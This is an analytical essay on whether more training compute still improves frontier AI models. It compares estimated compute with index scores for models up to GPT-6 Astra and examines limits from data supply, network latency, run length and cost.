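In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies had liked scaling because larger training runs reliably produced better models, which made it a low-risk way to spend money. He expected another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform AI, and thought the field was returning to an age of research, with big computers.

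Sutskever now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company with far less compute than OpenAI, so this view also suits his business. His claim is about where the next large gains will come from, and it can be right even if loss keeps falling exactly as the scaling law predicts.

### GPT-5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest case of a model that improved without more training compute. By the estimates used earlier, OpenAI trained it with about 10²⁶ FLOP, between a fifth and four-fifths of GPT-4.5's total. Based on compute alone, GPT-5 should have scored 1 to 6 points lower than GPT-4.5, but it scored 150, which is 12.4 points higher.

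All the other changes together, including longer thinking and new training methods, therefore added 13 to 18 points. At the Llama rate, a gain of that size would take 40 to 200 times the compute.

Epoch AI attributes much of the gain to the new post-training methods behind reasoning models. It estimates that these methods let a developer match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch's illustration, a model that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The saving depends on the benchmark, and Epoch had little data to estimate it from.

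OpenAI also lacked the chips for the hundredfold increase in compute that is normal between GPT generations, which would have meant using more than 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4's successor. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. Transformer concluded that OpenAI would have had to commit around half its chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve users and run experiments.

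A company that wants to release a model a hundred times larger every two years has to increase its compute tenfold each year, which the researcher You considered unrealistic. Releasing one every three years would require nearly fivefold growth each year. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, too slowly for either schedule.

GPT-5 fits Sutskever's view, since a research advance improved it more than a larger training run would have. But the advance also gave OpenAI a new use for compute, and Epoch expected that scaling up RL would soon stop being cheap. In September 2025, Epoch therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it said the forecast could be wrong if good training data or RL tasks ran short.

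Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, similarly wrote that pretraining would return once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

### Grok 4 and Llama 4 Behemoth

In 2025 the largest models were often not the best. Epoch AI noted that the compute used for the largest models had been growing fivefold a year, yet most of the leading models released since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. One of these models, OpenAI's o3, scored 21 points above GPT-4. At the Llama rate, tripling the compute would account for about 4 of those points.

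xAI took the opposite approach with Grok 4, released in July 2025. Outside analysts commonly put its training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times GPT-4's. Other estimates range from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, though Transformer calls the upper figure dubious. Epoch's cost estimate of about $500 million gives 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation.

xAI said it had used about ten times as much RL compute as for the reasoning version of Grok 3, which brought RL roughly level with pretraining. If pretraining stayed the same, total training compute about doubled, which predicts a gain of 2 points. Epoch's scores rose by 7.8, from 139.1 to 146.9. Much of the difference may come from longer thinking, because the Grok 3 that Epoch scored was probably the version that answers without a long chain of reasoning.

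Grok 4 only matched o3, which was three months older. A month later, GPT-5 beat Grok 4 by 3 points with about a fifth of the training compute. Compute alone would have put Grok 4 almost 6 points ahead of GPT-5, so OpenAI's other advantages added about 9 points, as much as 12 times the compute would have. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result".

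The extra compute used for Grok 4 may still have been useful. xAI reached the level of o3 within about two years of starting, and it may have spent more on compute to make up for methods it didn't have.

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is harder to judge. Meta previewed the model in April 2025 but didn't release it alongside the smaller Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. According to Epoch, Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat other companies' best models on benchmarks.

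Epoch's index has no score for Behemoth, so there is no gain to compare with a prediction. Maverick scored 133.0, 14 points below o3, which came out the same month. This suggests that Meta's methods were behind, since o3 reached its higher score with less than three times GPT-4's compute. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark scored 152.6, almost 20 points above Maverick. At the Llama rate, Meta would have needed nearly 300 times as much compute to get that gain from compute alone.

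### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch's list has no score for it, but Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from public and internal benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the launch, estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. Anthropic's models had been gaining 15 to 16 points a year, so the 8-point jump equals about six months of progress at that rate.

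The apparent speed-up depends on where the new trend starts. Anthropic calculated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the change began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The analysis takes its title from the second figure, although that figure is based on a single new model.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute the model took. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed about 10²⁷ FLOP based on Anthropic's total supply of compute. Applying the worked example's method to Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 gives the same answer. The match adds little support, because both figures start from the size of the fleet.

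If Mythos Preview used ten times as much compute as Opus 4.6, the increase would explain the whole jump at the Llama rate. A threefold increase would explain about half. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the compute for either model. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview was the first of a new tier of models, larger than the Opus models. Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later, was back on Anthropic's old trend, which would make sense if the jump came mainly from size.

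Anthropic gave a different account, saying the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It gave some details to outside reviewers but otherwise withheld them. Anthropic was addressing whether its AI had begun to speed up its own development, and did not say how much of the gain came from a larger training run. A research advance could also have made a larger run worthwhile.

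The gain may look larger on Anthropic's index than it would on Epoch's, because Anthropic may have optimised its models more for its internal tests. Later public scores suggest that most of the gain was real. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5 on Epoch's index, 7.5 points above Opus 4.6.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, confirmed Epoch's forecast. OpenAI called it the company's largest training run (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research, said OpenAI had pretrained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (吕, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, 2026). The chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*.

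OpenAI hasn't published the FLOP. If the chips were GB200s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, the sum is:

- 100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The length of the run is a guess, and RL would add to the total. You had expected the first new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP no earlier than 2027, so OpenAI reached or nearly reached that mark somewhat early.

The run can also be used to check the worked example's assumption that a developer gives a quarter of its fleet to the final run. A hundred thousand GB200s equal about 253,000 H100e, which is 15% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and a smaller share of its fleet by the summer of 2026. The worked example's 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 1.9 GW fleet may therefore be too high, unless RL made up most of the difference.

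OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier:

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific work on a computer | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using ordinary software | 65.7% | 72.6% |
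| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

On FrontierMath Tier 4, wrong answers fell from 17% to 2.4%, a cut of 86%. The percentages fit a test of about 40 problems, so the difference is roughly six problems. If the slope from the MMLU-Pro regression applied here, the gain would have required nearly 500 times the compute, which is impossible for two models released two months apart. Either errors on this test must fall faster with compute, or training aimed at mathematics produced much of the gain.

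*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) shows the same unevenness in ECI scores. Astra scored 166 overall, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, 3 points below Fable 5.1. A larger pretraining run should help with most subjects, so these differences probably reflect what each company focused on in its data and RL.

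The size of the gain over GPT-5.6 Sol depends on who measures it and how. The two models scored almost the same, 61.2 to 60.9, on the version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in OpenAI's announcement. Six days after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026), the company behind the index, reported a 6-point gain on its current version. But Astra did worse than its predecessor on the company's test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations.

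The software around a model also affects its score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it selected, and 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning between steps, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The first setup cost $26,000 and the second $19,000.

GPT-5 is a better starting point for judging the effect of compute because there is a rough estimate of how much it used. Between GPT-5 and Astra, OpenAI's score rose 16 points in 13 months, while training compute rose about 8.6-fold. The increase in compute alone would account for 7.5 points, a little under half the gain. Using the lowest and highest Llama rates, compute's share would range from a quarter to two-thirds.

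At 8 points per tenfold increase, 16 points corresponds to a hundredfold increase in effective compute. Dividing that by 8.6 leaves a factor of about 12 for better methods, data and everything else. Epoch's best guess of tenfold software progress a year gives almost the same figure over 13 months. The match is partly luck, because the inputs have large errors.

Besides making Astra's training run larger, OpenAI gave other AI models a significant role in supervising it for the first time. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman also said that much of the compute went into safety and alignment, which may have made the model safer without raising its test scores. He declined to describe its architecture, so outsiders can't tell how much larger it is than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token, which is some evidence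 that it's larger, but OpenAI may have other reasons to charge more.

### Five fleets and their best models

If model quality depended only on compute, the company with the most chips would have the best model. The table lists the five chip fleets that Epoch AI estimated for December 2025, with each company's highest ECI score at that time and six months later. Chips in use at the end of a year help train the next year's models, so the later scores may be the fairer comparison.

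| Developer | Fleet, million H100e (90% range) | Best ECI, end of 2025 | Best ECI, end of June 2026 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 154.6 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 150.0 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 133.0 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 152.6 (Muse Spark) |
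| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 146.9 (Grok 4) | 152.1 (Grok 4.20) |

At the end of 2025, companies with more chips had higher-scoring models, except that Meta had more chips than SpaceXAI but a much weaker model. By June, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, although its fleet had been about two-thirds as large in December. Google DeepMind had nearly as many chips as OpenAI and was 7 points behind.

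The differences in compute are also too small to explain the differences in score. OpenAI's fleet was 2.8 times the size of SpaceXAI's, which at the Llama rate would account for a gap of less than 4 points. The best and worst scores were 22 points apart in December and 10 in June. Methods, data and the timing of releases must explain most of those gaps.

A company's total fleet is also a poor measure of how much compute goes into its best model. In 2025 Anthropic put a larger share of its compute spending into research and training than OpenAI did. For Google and Meta, Epoch has to guess how much of the parent company's compute goes to the AI lab. OpenAI's "Pro" versions also use extra compute on each answer. With the ordinary GPT-5.2 instead, OpenAI's lead over Google in December shrinks from 2 points to almost nothing.

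The link looks weaker still when companies outside the table are included. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, higher than anything Google, Meta or SpaceXAI had released by then. Epoch AI warns that developers of open-weight models may optimise them more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make the gap to the leaders look smaller than it is. Even so, having a very large fleet isn't enough to keep a company ahead of a well-run rival with fewer chips.

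### Predicted and observed gains

The predictions below use 8 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute and leave out every other change.

| Jump | Change in training compute | Predicted gain | Observed gain | What else changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 6 to 28 times | 6 to 12 | 11 | Two years of better methods |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 0.2 to 0.8 times | −6 to −1 | 12 | New RL methods, longer thinking |
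| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | about 2 times | 2 | 8 | Ten times the RL, longer thinking |
| GPT-4 to Llama 4 Behemoth | over 3 times | over 4 | no score | A different developer's methods |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | unknown | unknown | 8, on Anthropic's index | Undisclosed research |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | about 8.6 times | 7.5 | 16 | A year of better methods, AI supervision |

The observed gain was not clearly below the prediction in any of these cases, but compute was not the only change. Better methods also raised every score, and they could have hidden a run in which the extra compute did very little.

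Most of the compute figures are outside estimates, and a threefold error changes a prediction by almost 4 points. The Llama rate is also uncertain because it comes from models that use ordinary pretraining, don't reason at length, and are much smaller than the runs in the table. The rate was already falling between the two larger Llama models. If it keeps falling, compute contributed less to Astra than the table suggests.

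The scores also change, because Epoch recalculates the whole index whenever it adds benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in the August data and 162 in Lee's comparison. Developers can also cancel a disappointing run, give the model a more modest name or keep it private, so the public record probably overrepresents successes.

OpenAI could provide a much better test by publishing the training compute of the three versions of GPT-5.6 it released on the same day in July 2026. They scored 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2. If they differ mainly in size, comparing their training compute with their scores would show how much compute adds at the frontier when the methods stay the same.

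The next large run may also be informative. PC Gamer reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there were plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online after Astra. If OpenAI used all of them for one run with the same length, kind of chip and methods as Astra's, the Llama rate predicts a gain of about 5 points. To keep up the recent pace of 14 points a year, OpenAI would need a gain of that size about every four months.

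## Looking for the point where more compute stops helping

More compute could stop helping because a model reaches a hard ceiling, beyond which adding chips would not improve it. Well before that, chips might spend so much time waiting for one another that ten times as many would do only five times the work. Or the chips might work well and the model might improve, but too little to justify the cost.

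The larger run in the worked example uses about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and several proposed limits are not far above that. Usually only one limit matters at a time. In *MLSYS·IM*, Reddi (2026) calls the tightest limit binding, meaning that loosening any other would gain nothing.

### How much text there is

Under the scaling law used earlier, the best use of 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP is to train a model with about 9.5 trillion parameters on about 140 trillion tokens of text. The run at 1.9 GW needs about 60 trillion tokens.

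Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper they later updated with figures for 2024, estimated how much public text people have written. Google's index covers roughly 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each and four bytes to a token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they got these totals:

| Source | Trillion tokens | 95% range |
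|---|---:|---:|
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 |
| All pages indexed by search engines | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| The whole web, including pages search engines don't reach | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |

Much of this text is too low in quality or too repetitive to be useful. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use between 10% and 40% of it, and that training on the good text several times is like having three to five times as much of it. If 20% is usable and repetition multiplies that by four, the indexed web provides the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. That would be enough for a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, six times the size of the larger run in the example. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the update, puts the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

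If each token is counted only once, the same estimate leaves about 100 trillion tokens of good text, so the developer would have to train on it about 1.4 times. If the size of the indexed web is at the low end of its estimated range, there are only 26 trillion good tokens, and the run would need more than five passes.

The number of tokens needed also depends on the type of model and how much of the compute goes to RL. If an MoE model's best ratio of tokens to active parameters were three times as high, the same run would need about 240 trillion tokens. At the original ratio, if the developer used half the FLOP for RL, pretraining would need only about 100 trillion.

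### Reading the same text again

The best-known result on repeating training data dates from 2023. According to the summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), up to about four passes over the same text work almost as well as fresh text, useful gains continue to about 16 passes, and gains end at 40.

That result came with a formula in which extra passes become worthless but never do harm. In practice they can, because a model eventually memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that also apply to new text. This is called overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters and 16 passes, and added a penalty for overfitting to the loss formula. Its simplest version is:

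penalty = *P* × *R* × *N*/*U*

Here *R* is the number of passes after the first, *N* the number of parameters, *U* the number of different tokens and *P* a fitted constant. A larger model overfits faster on the same text. In one test with 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best choice under the ordinary formula was 700 million parameters and ten passes. Under a fuller version of the new formula, it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model's loss was 0.14 lower.

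The model in the worked example is very large, but it also has a lot of training text. With 100 trillion different tokens and 1.4 passes over them, the simple formula gives a penalty more than 200 times smaller than for the three-pass model in that test. Five passes would be riskier. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extrapolates from its experiments that the four-pass rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters, and that larger ones should be trained with fewer passes.

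Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, finds that as data becomes more expensive, developers should use smaller datasets and make more passes over them.

### What unlimited compute gets from fixed text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get with only 200 million training tokens but unlimited compute. With ordinary settings, extra passes over the data and larger models eventually raised the loss, and the lowest loss they reached was 3.75.

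The researchers then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero and makes memorising harder, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Loss now kept falling as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered loss further. Three models of 300 million parameters together reached a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The estimated limit was 3.17 if both the number and the size of the models grew indefinitely.

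A developer using ordinary settings would need 5.17 times as much text to get that result. That figure is partly extrapolated, but matching the best group of models the team trained would still take 3.75 times as much text. Running many models for every answer takes a lot of compute, so the team also trained a single small model on the output of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

Kim and colleagues' fits give an irreducible loss between 1.89 and 1.96, so lowering the loss from 3.75 to 3.17 removes about a third of the reducible part. Under the scaling law used earlier, ten times the compute removes about the same share when there is enough fresh text. Unlimited compute therefore gave a useful but limited gain. The largest dataset Kim and colleagues tested had 1.6 billion tokens, and the worked example needs nearly 90,000 times as many.

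In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also trained models on copies of the text with random tokens hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. They also found that a shortage of text hurts larger models more, which the standard formula doesn't account for.

### Text written by models

Developers can also make more text by having a model rewrite existing text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of natural and synthetic text. Rewritten text alone was no better than web text. But when the dataset was large, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. The natural text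 was unfiltered, so some of the gain may have come from cleaning it up. Larger models also tolerated less synthetic text, so the method may help less for a model with trillions of parameters.

Rewriting the same documents repeatedly brings diminishing returns. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), 32 rewritten versions of each document were as useful as 1.48 times as much original text, and more versions would probably have added little. Inserting model-written explanations between the parts of a document raised the figure to 1.80. The model that wrote the new text, Llama 3.1 8B, had already been trained on far more than the experiment's 200 million tokens, so some of the benefit may have come from that training.

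Images and video are another source of training data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that they hold the equivalent of 300 trillion and 1,350 trillion tokens respectively, though a model may learn much less about language or mathematics from a token of video than from a token of text.

At 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a shortage of text will probably make training somewhat less efficient, but more compute should still help. A run ten times larger would need about 420 trillion tokens, slightly more than the estimated stock of text, even counting repeated use.

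### Why chips end up waiting

Even with unlimited text, a developer can't keep speeding up a training run by adding chips, because some of the work has to happen in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculated how large a three-month run could get before this becomes a problem.

Training software takes the text in batches. It runs one batch through the model, works out how to adjust the weights, and applies the adjustments before it starts the next batch. Within a batch, each layer has to wait for the output of the layer before. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph usually assume a batch of 4 million tokens and 100 layers, each with two large matrix multiplications. For the 10 GW run, that means:

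- 140 trillion tokens ÷ 4 million ≈ 35 million batches
- 100 days ÷ 35 million batches ≈ 0.25 seconds per batch
- 0.25 seconds ÷ 400 multiplications in a row ≈ 0.6 milliseconds each

There are 400 multiplications because the software goes forwards through the layers to make predictions and backwards to work out the adjustments. Starting a multiplication on a chip and passing on the result takes at least about 9 microseconds, and the run allows about 70 times that long for each one. A larger run has to get through more batches in the same 100 days, so it has less time for each batch.

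Larger batches would help, but only up to a point. The software averages the adjustments suggested by all the tokens in a batch, and once that average is accurate, more tokens add little. The improvement from one step is roughly:

improvement = maximum ÷ (1 + *b*₀/*b*)

Here *b* is the batch size and *b*₀ is the critical batch size, at which a training step makes half the maximum possible progress. Quadrupling the batch from there raises that share from 50% to 80%, so four times the compute gives 1.6 times the progress. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, so 5.3 times the compute would make it only 32% larger.

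The chips must also exchange data. A developer can split the work by giving each chip a different part of the batch, different layers, different experts, or a piece of the same layer. When a group of chips adds up its results, each chip receives about two numbers for every number in the summed result. Spreading the work over more chips gives each one less arithmetic, but the data it receives doesn't shrink as fast. At some point, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic.

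### Where the network limit lies

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph define the limit as the run size at which utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. The last three rows describe hypothetical improvements to the H100.

| Hardware | Dense model, FLOP | Sparse model, FLOP |
|---|---:|---:|
| A100, the H100's predecessor | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100 with a tenth of the delay | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
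| H100s all linked as fast as those in one server | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

The limit for a dense model on H100s is 2.5 times the size of the 10 GW run. If the developer keeps its old chips and fills the added 8.1 GW with new ones that do twice the work per watt, the run would use 1.42 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the limit would be only 1.4 times that.

Beyond this limit, more chips still help, but many of them sit idle. Utilisation typically falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times the chips do about five times the work. By the scaling law, that would cut the reducible loss by about a quarter, instead of the third that ten times the work would give.

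The hard barrier comes at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, some 2,500 times the size of the 10 GW run. At that size, the unavoidable delays alone take up the full three months, so adding chips would not help.

Newer hardware can raise or lower the limit. The H100 reaches it earlier than the older A100 because Nvidia increased the speed of arithmetic more than the speed of the links between servers. The GB200 does arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, but its racks join 72 GPUs with fast links, compared with eight in an H100 server, so more traffic can avoid the slower network. GPT-6 Astra's run on chips of this generation doesn't show whether the limit rose or fell, because the run was well below every limit in the table.

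The batch size matters more than the chip, because the limit grows with the square of the batch size. *Power Lines* (2025) cites measurements that put the critical batch size at 22.91 × *D*^0.47 tokens, where *D* is the number of training tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used the same formula to choose batches for runs of up to 152 billion tokens. If the formula still held at 140 trillion tokens, the critical batch would be about 100 million tokens, 25 times the usual assumption, and the limit would be about 600 times higher for a model with the same number of layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that a rule from DeepSeek, in which the batch size grows even faster, would raise the limit to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though they consider that rather optimistic.

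Some of the waiting already shows up on much smaller clusters. Reddi gives a standard formula for the time that *N* chips need to add up *M* bytes of results:

time = 2 × (*N* − 1)/*N* × *M*/*B* + 2 × (*N* − 1) × *α*

*B* is the speed of the link and *α* is the delay of each message. As chips are added, the first part levels off near 2*M*/*B*, while the second keeps growing. Combining many small exchanges into a few large ones reduces the second part. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that engineers did this for Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, and kept about 80% efficiency on 4,096 GPUs. In simulations of up to about 8,000 GPUs, *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) found that faster links between servers could make training up to 4.2 times as efficient. Both tests spread a fixed job over more chips, which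 is harder than enlarging the job as chips are added.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also leave out hardware failures. In the worked example, 2.3 million H100s would fill about 288,000 servers. If each server failed once every five years, one would fail about every nine minutes.

### Why developers don't just train for longer

A developer could get more FLOP from the same chips by running them for a year instead of 100 days. Epoch AI found that the largest language models' training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but argues that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile.

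A long run has to start early, with older chips and methods. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a certain date, and chips and methods together become *g* times as efficient each year. A run of *T* years gets compute in proportion to *T*, but by starting *T* years earlier it loses a factor of *g*ᵀ. The developer should therefore choose the *T* that makes *T*/*g*ᵀ as large as possible, which is:

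*T* = 1 ÷ ln *g*

Epoch assumes that each year a dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute and methods become three times as efficient, so *g* is 4.05. The best length for a training run is then 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the past trend continues, developers would reach that length around May 2027. If methods instead improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch's newer best guess, the best length is 4.6 months.

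Extending the worked example's run from 100 days to 8.6 months would give it 2.6 times the compute. Effective compute would rise by only about 40% after accounting for what the developer loses by starting earlier. The loss would be smaller if the developer could add new chips during the run, which Epoch thinks is possible.

A developer can make this gain only once. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so when runs stop getting longer, compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster.

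### The floor on loss is not a ceiling on ability

The irreducible loss measures how unpredictable text is, and no amount of compute can take a model below it. At 1.9 GW, the scaling law predicts a loss only 0.039 above this floor, but that doesn't mean the model is near a limit on capability.

If a web page lists the results of 100 coin tosses, the best possible prediction gives each side a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 per toss. This loss is irreducible, because even complete knowledge of physics would not improve the prediction. A better model can still reduce its loss on a page that shows two seven-digit numbers and their product, because the two numbers determine every digit of the product. A model that can multiply has a loss of almost zero on those digits.

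A model at the floor would therefore be extraordinarily capable, because it would predict the next step of a proof or the next line of a program as well as the preceding text allowed. RL can also teach it skills beyond those in the text, because it rewards solving problems rather than imitating how people wrote about them.

However, the floor does matter to someone who only wants better predictions of ordinary text, because little improvement is left. Its height is also uncertain. It is 1.82 in the refit and around 0.1 higher in Kim and colleagues' fits, which used different text. That difference is larger than the reducible loss of the 1.9 GW model.

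### What the next tenfold costs

At $2 per chip-hour, the 10 GW run costs about $11 billion. OpenAI's reported cloud spending in 2025, about $14.5 billion per gigawatt, gives a similar figure of $10 billion. The rest of the table assumes that the price stays constant, enough text is available and utilisation doesn't fall.

| Training compute | Cost of the run | Reducible loss | Cost of each further 0.001 cut in loss |
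|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | $11 billion | 0.0288 | – |
| 7.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP | $110 billion | 0.0191 | $10 billion |
| 7.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP | $1.1 trillion | 0.0127 | $150 billion |
| 7.9 × 10³⁰ FLOP | $11 trillion | 0.0084 | $2.3 trillion |

Each tenfold increase in compute costs ten times as much as the one before and reduces loss by a third less, so the cost of the same improvement rises 15-fold each time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 H100 rental prices of about $3.50 an hour.

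An investor should stop when the next step costs more than the profit it adds. Suppose profit grows as a power *p* of training compute. Going from $11 billion to $110 billion costs an extra $99 billion, and multiplies profit by 10ᵖ. The step pays off only if the present model's lifetime profit, before training costs, is at least:

$99 billion ÷ (10ᵖ − 1)

| How profit grows with compute | Profit the present model must earn |
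|---|---:|
| In proportion (*p* = 1) | $11 billion |
| With the square root (*p* = 0.5) | $46 billion |
| As fast as reducible loss falls (*p* = 0.178) | $195 billion |
| *p* = 0.05 | $810 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. A $110 billion training run would be hard to justify on that revenue unless profit grew almost in proportion to compute or the market was about to become much larger.

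The investor also has little time to earn the money back. If hardware and methods improve at Epoch's rates, a rival could match the $110 billion model two years later for about $7 billion. The final run is also only part of the cost, because experiments take most of the R&D compute. But a company might pay for an unprofitable step to avoid losing customers to a competitor, so spending could continue past the point this calculation suggests.

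### How large runs could be by 2031

The next table starts from the rough estimate of 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra in 2026 and applies three growth rates. The lowest is the growth rate of the worked example's fleet if it reaches 10 GW at the end of 2029. The middle is the recent growth rate of the computing power of AI chips sold. The highest is the past growth rate of the largest training runs, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put at 4.2 times a year. The parameter and token counts are for a dense model with the best split of compute between the two. The costs assume compute keeps getting cheaper at Epoch's rate.

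| Growth per year | Largest run in 2031 | Parameters | Tokens | Cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.8 times | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 14 trillion | 200 trillion | $5 billion |
| 2.5 times | 8.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 32 trillion | 440 trillion | $26 billion |
| 4.2 times | 1.1 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 120 trillion | 1,500 trillion | $350 billion |

At the lowest rate, none of the limits would stop a developer before 2031. At the middle rate, text would be running short and the run would already have passed the H100's network limit. At the highest rate, the run would need nearly four times the estimated stock of text and cost more than any company now spends on compute in a year, so the past trend is unlikely to last that long.

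Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock of text around 2028, with a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Training compute would have to grow almost eightfold a year from Astra's level to reach that size by then. Their range extends to 2032, which now looks more realistic than their middle estimate of 2028.

### How much compute would be enough for human-level work

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares the computation used in training with the computation a brain does in a human life. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it does about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years. GPT-4's training used 20 times that, and GPT-4 could not do most people's jobs. Cotra also considered the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, which comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP. That may be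 far more than is needed, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence.

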